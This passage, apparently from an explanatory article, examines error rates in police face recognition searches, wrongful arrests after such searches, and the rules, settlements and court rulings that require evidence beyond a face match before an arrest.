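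A department can raise its match rate by accepting weaker resemblances, using better pictures or searching a gallery that includes more of its suspects, so the difference does not mean that New York's searches were four times as good. Neither figure measures how many matches were correct or how many led to arrests and convictions.

The results of police face recognition searches are rarely available, but Politico reported in 2023 that New Orleans police had completed 15 searches over most of a year. Nine found no match, and three of the six reported matches were wrong. Fifteen searches are too few to give a reliable error rate, but other departments could publish similar figures.

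The known wrongful arrests are few. By the ACLU's count, Dillon was at least the fifteenth person police in the United States wrongly arrested after a face search, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). Supporters of face searches can fairly point out that police have run hundreds of thousands of them, and that witnesses also identify innocent people without a face search.

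Dividing the 15 wrongful arrests by the number of searches would give a misleading error rate, because most searches do not lead to an arrest. If 100,000 searches led to 2,000 arrests, 20 of them wrongful, the error rate would be 0.02% of searches but 1% of arrests. The second figure matters more to someone who has been arrested, but it can't be calculated nationally because there is no national count of arrests that began with a face search.

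The number of known mistakes is also a minimum. Someone whose charges are dropped may never learn that a program selected them, and few people can afford to sue. Some innocent people plead guilty, so even a conviction does not prove that the match was right. Missed matches are even harder to count, because a robber whom the reviewer overlooked usually stays unknown.

Police could estimate the error rate of face recognition searches by following a random sample to the end of each case. They could also add test searches with known answers to reviewers' normal work, as White and colleagues suggest for passport offices. Until they do, the evidence doesn't support claims that face recognition solves thousands of cases or that it is usually wrong.

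### Rules that require other evidence

Many police policies forbid arrests based only on a face match. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet states that a search result is an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. According to Osorio's lawsuit, the Florence police had a similar rule.

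Officers often ignore such rules. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, summarises a Washington Post investigation that found officers had arrested the program's most likely match without investigating first. Of the 23 departments whose records the Post examined, 15 had made arrests without independent evidence. Guariglia, who writes for EFF, which wants to ban police use of face recognition, calls the practice routine. The Post's figures show that it was widespread, but not what share of arrests were made this way.

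A policy that requires only "corroboration" also leaves a gap, because a detective can satisfy it with a line-up. Detroit closed that gap in its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. The city agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Police must have independent and reliable evidence linking a search candidate to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

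Under those terms, the shop robber's phone record or a fingerprint from the till would count, but a customer's agreement that the licence photograph looked like the robber would not. The rule will sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty man when the frame is the only evidence. That delay seems reasonable when the alternative is relying on less than one bit of evidence.

In November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, applied a similar principle under the US Constitution. He allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue and ruled that police cannot arrest someone based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused for now to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. At this early stage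 a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

Requiring evidence beyond the match is sensible, even though probable cause requires only a fair probability and some matches would be strong enough alone. In the earlier examples, between 9% and 98.9% of the returned names were right, depending on the coverage and the threshold. A detective who has one blurred frame and a name rarely knows where in that range the search falls.

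Judges can enforce these rules only if they know that the police used a face search. Meredith thought there was "good reason" to believe that a judge would have refused the arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

Hiding a face recognition search can also harm the prosecution. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police in Cleveland investigating a killing applied for a warrant to search the home of a suspect named Tolbert without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The trial judge ruled the warrant invalid and excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.
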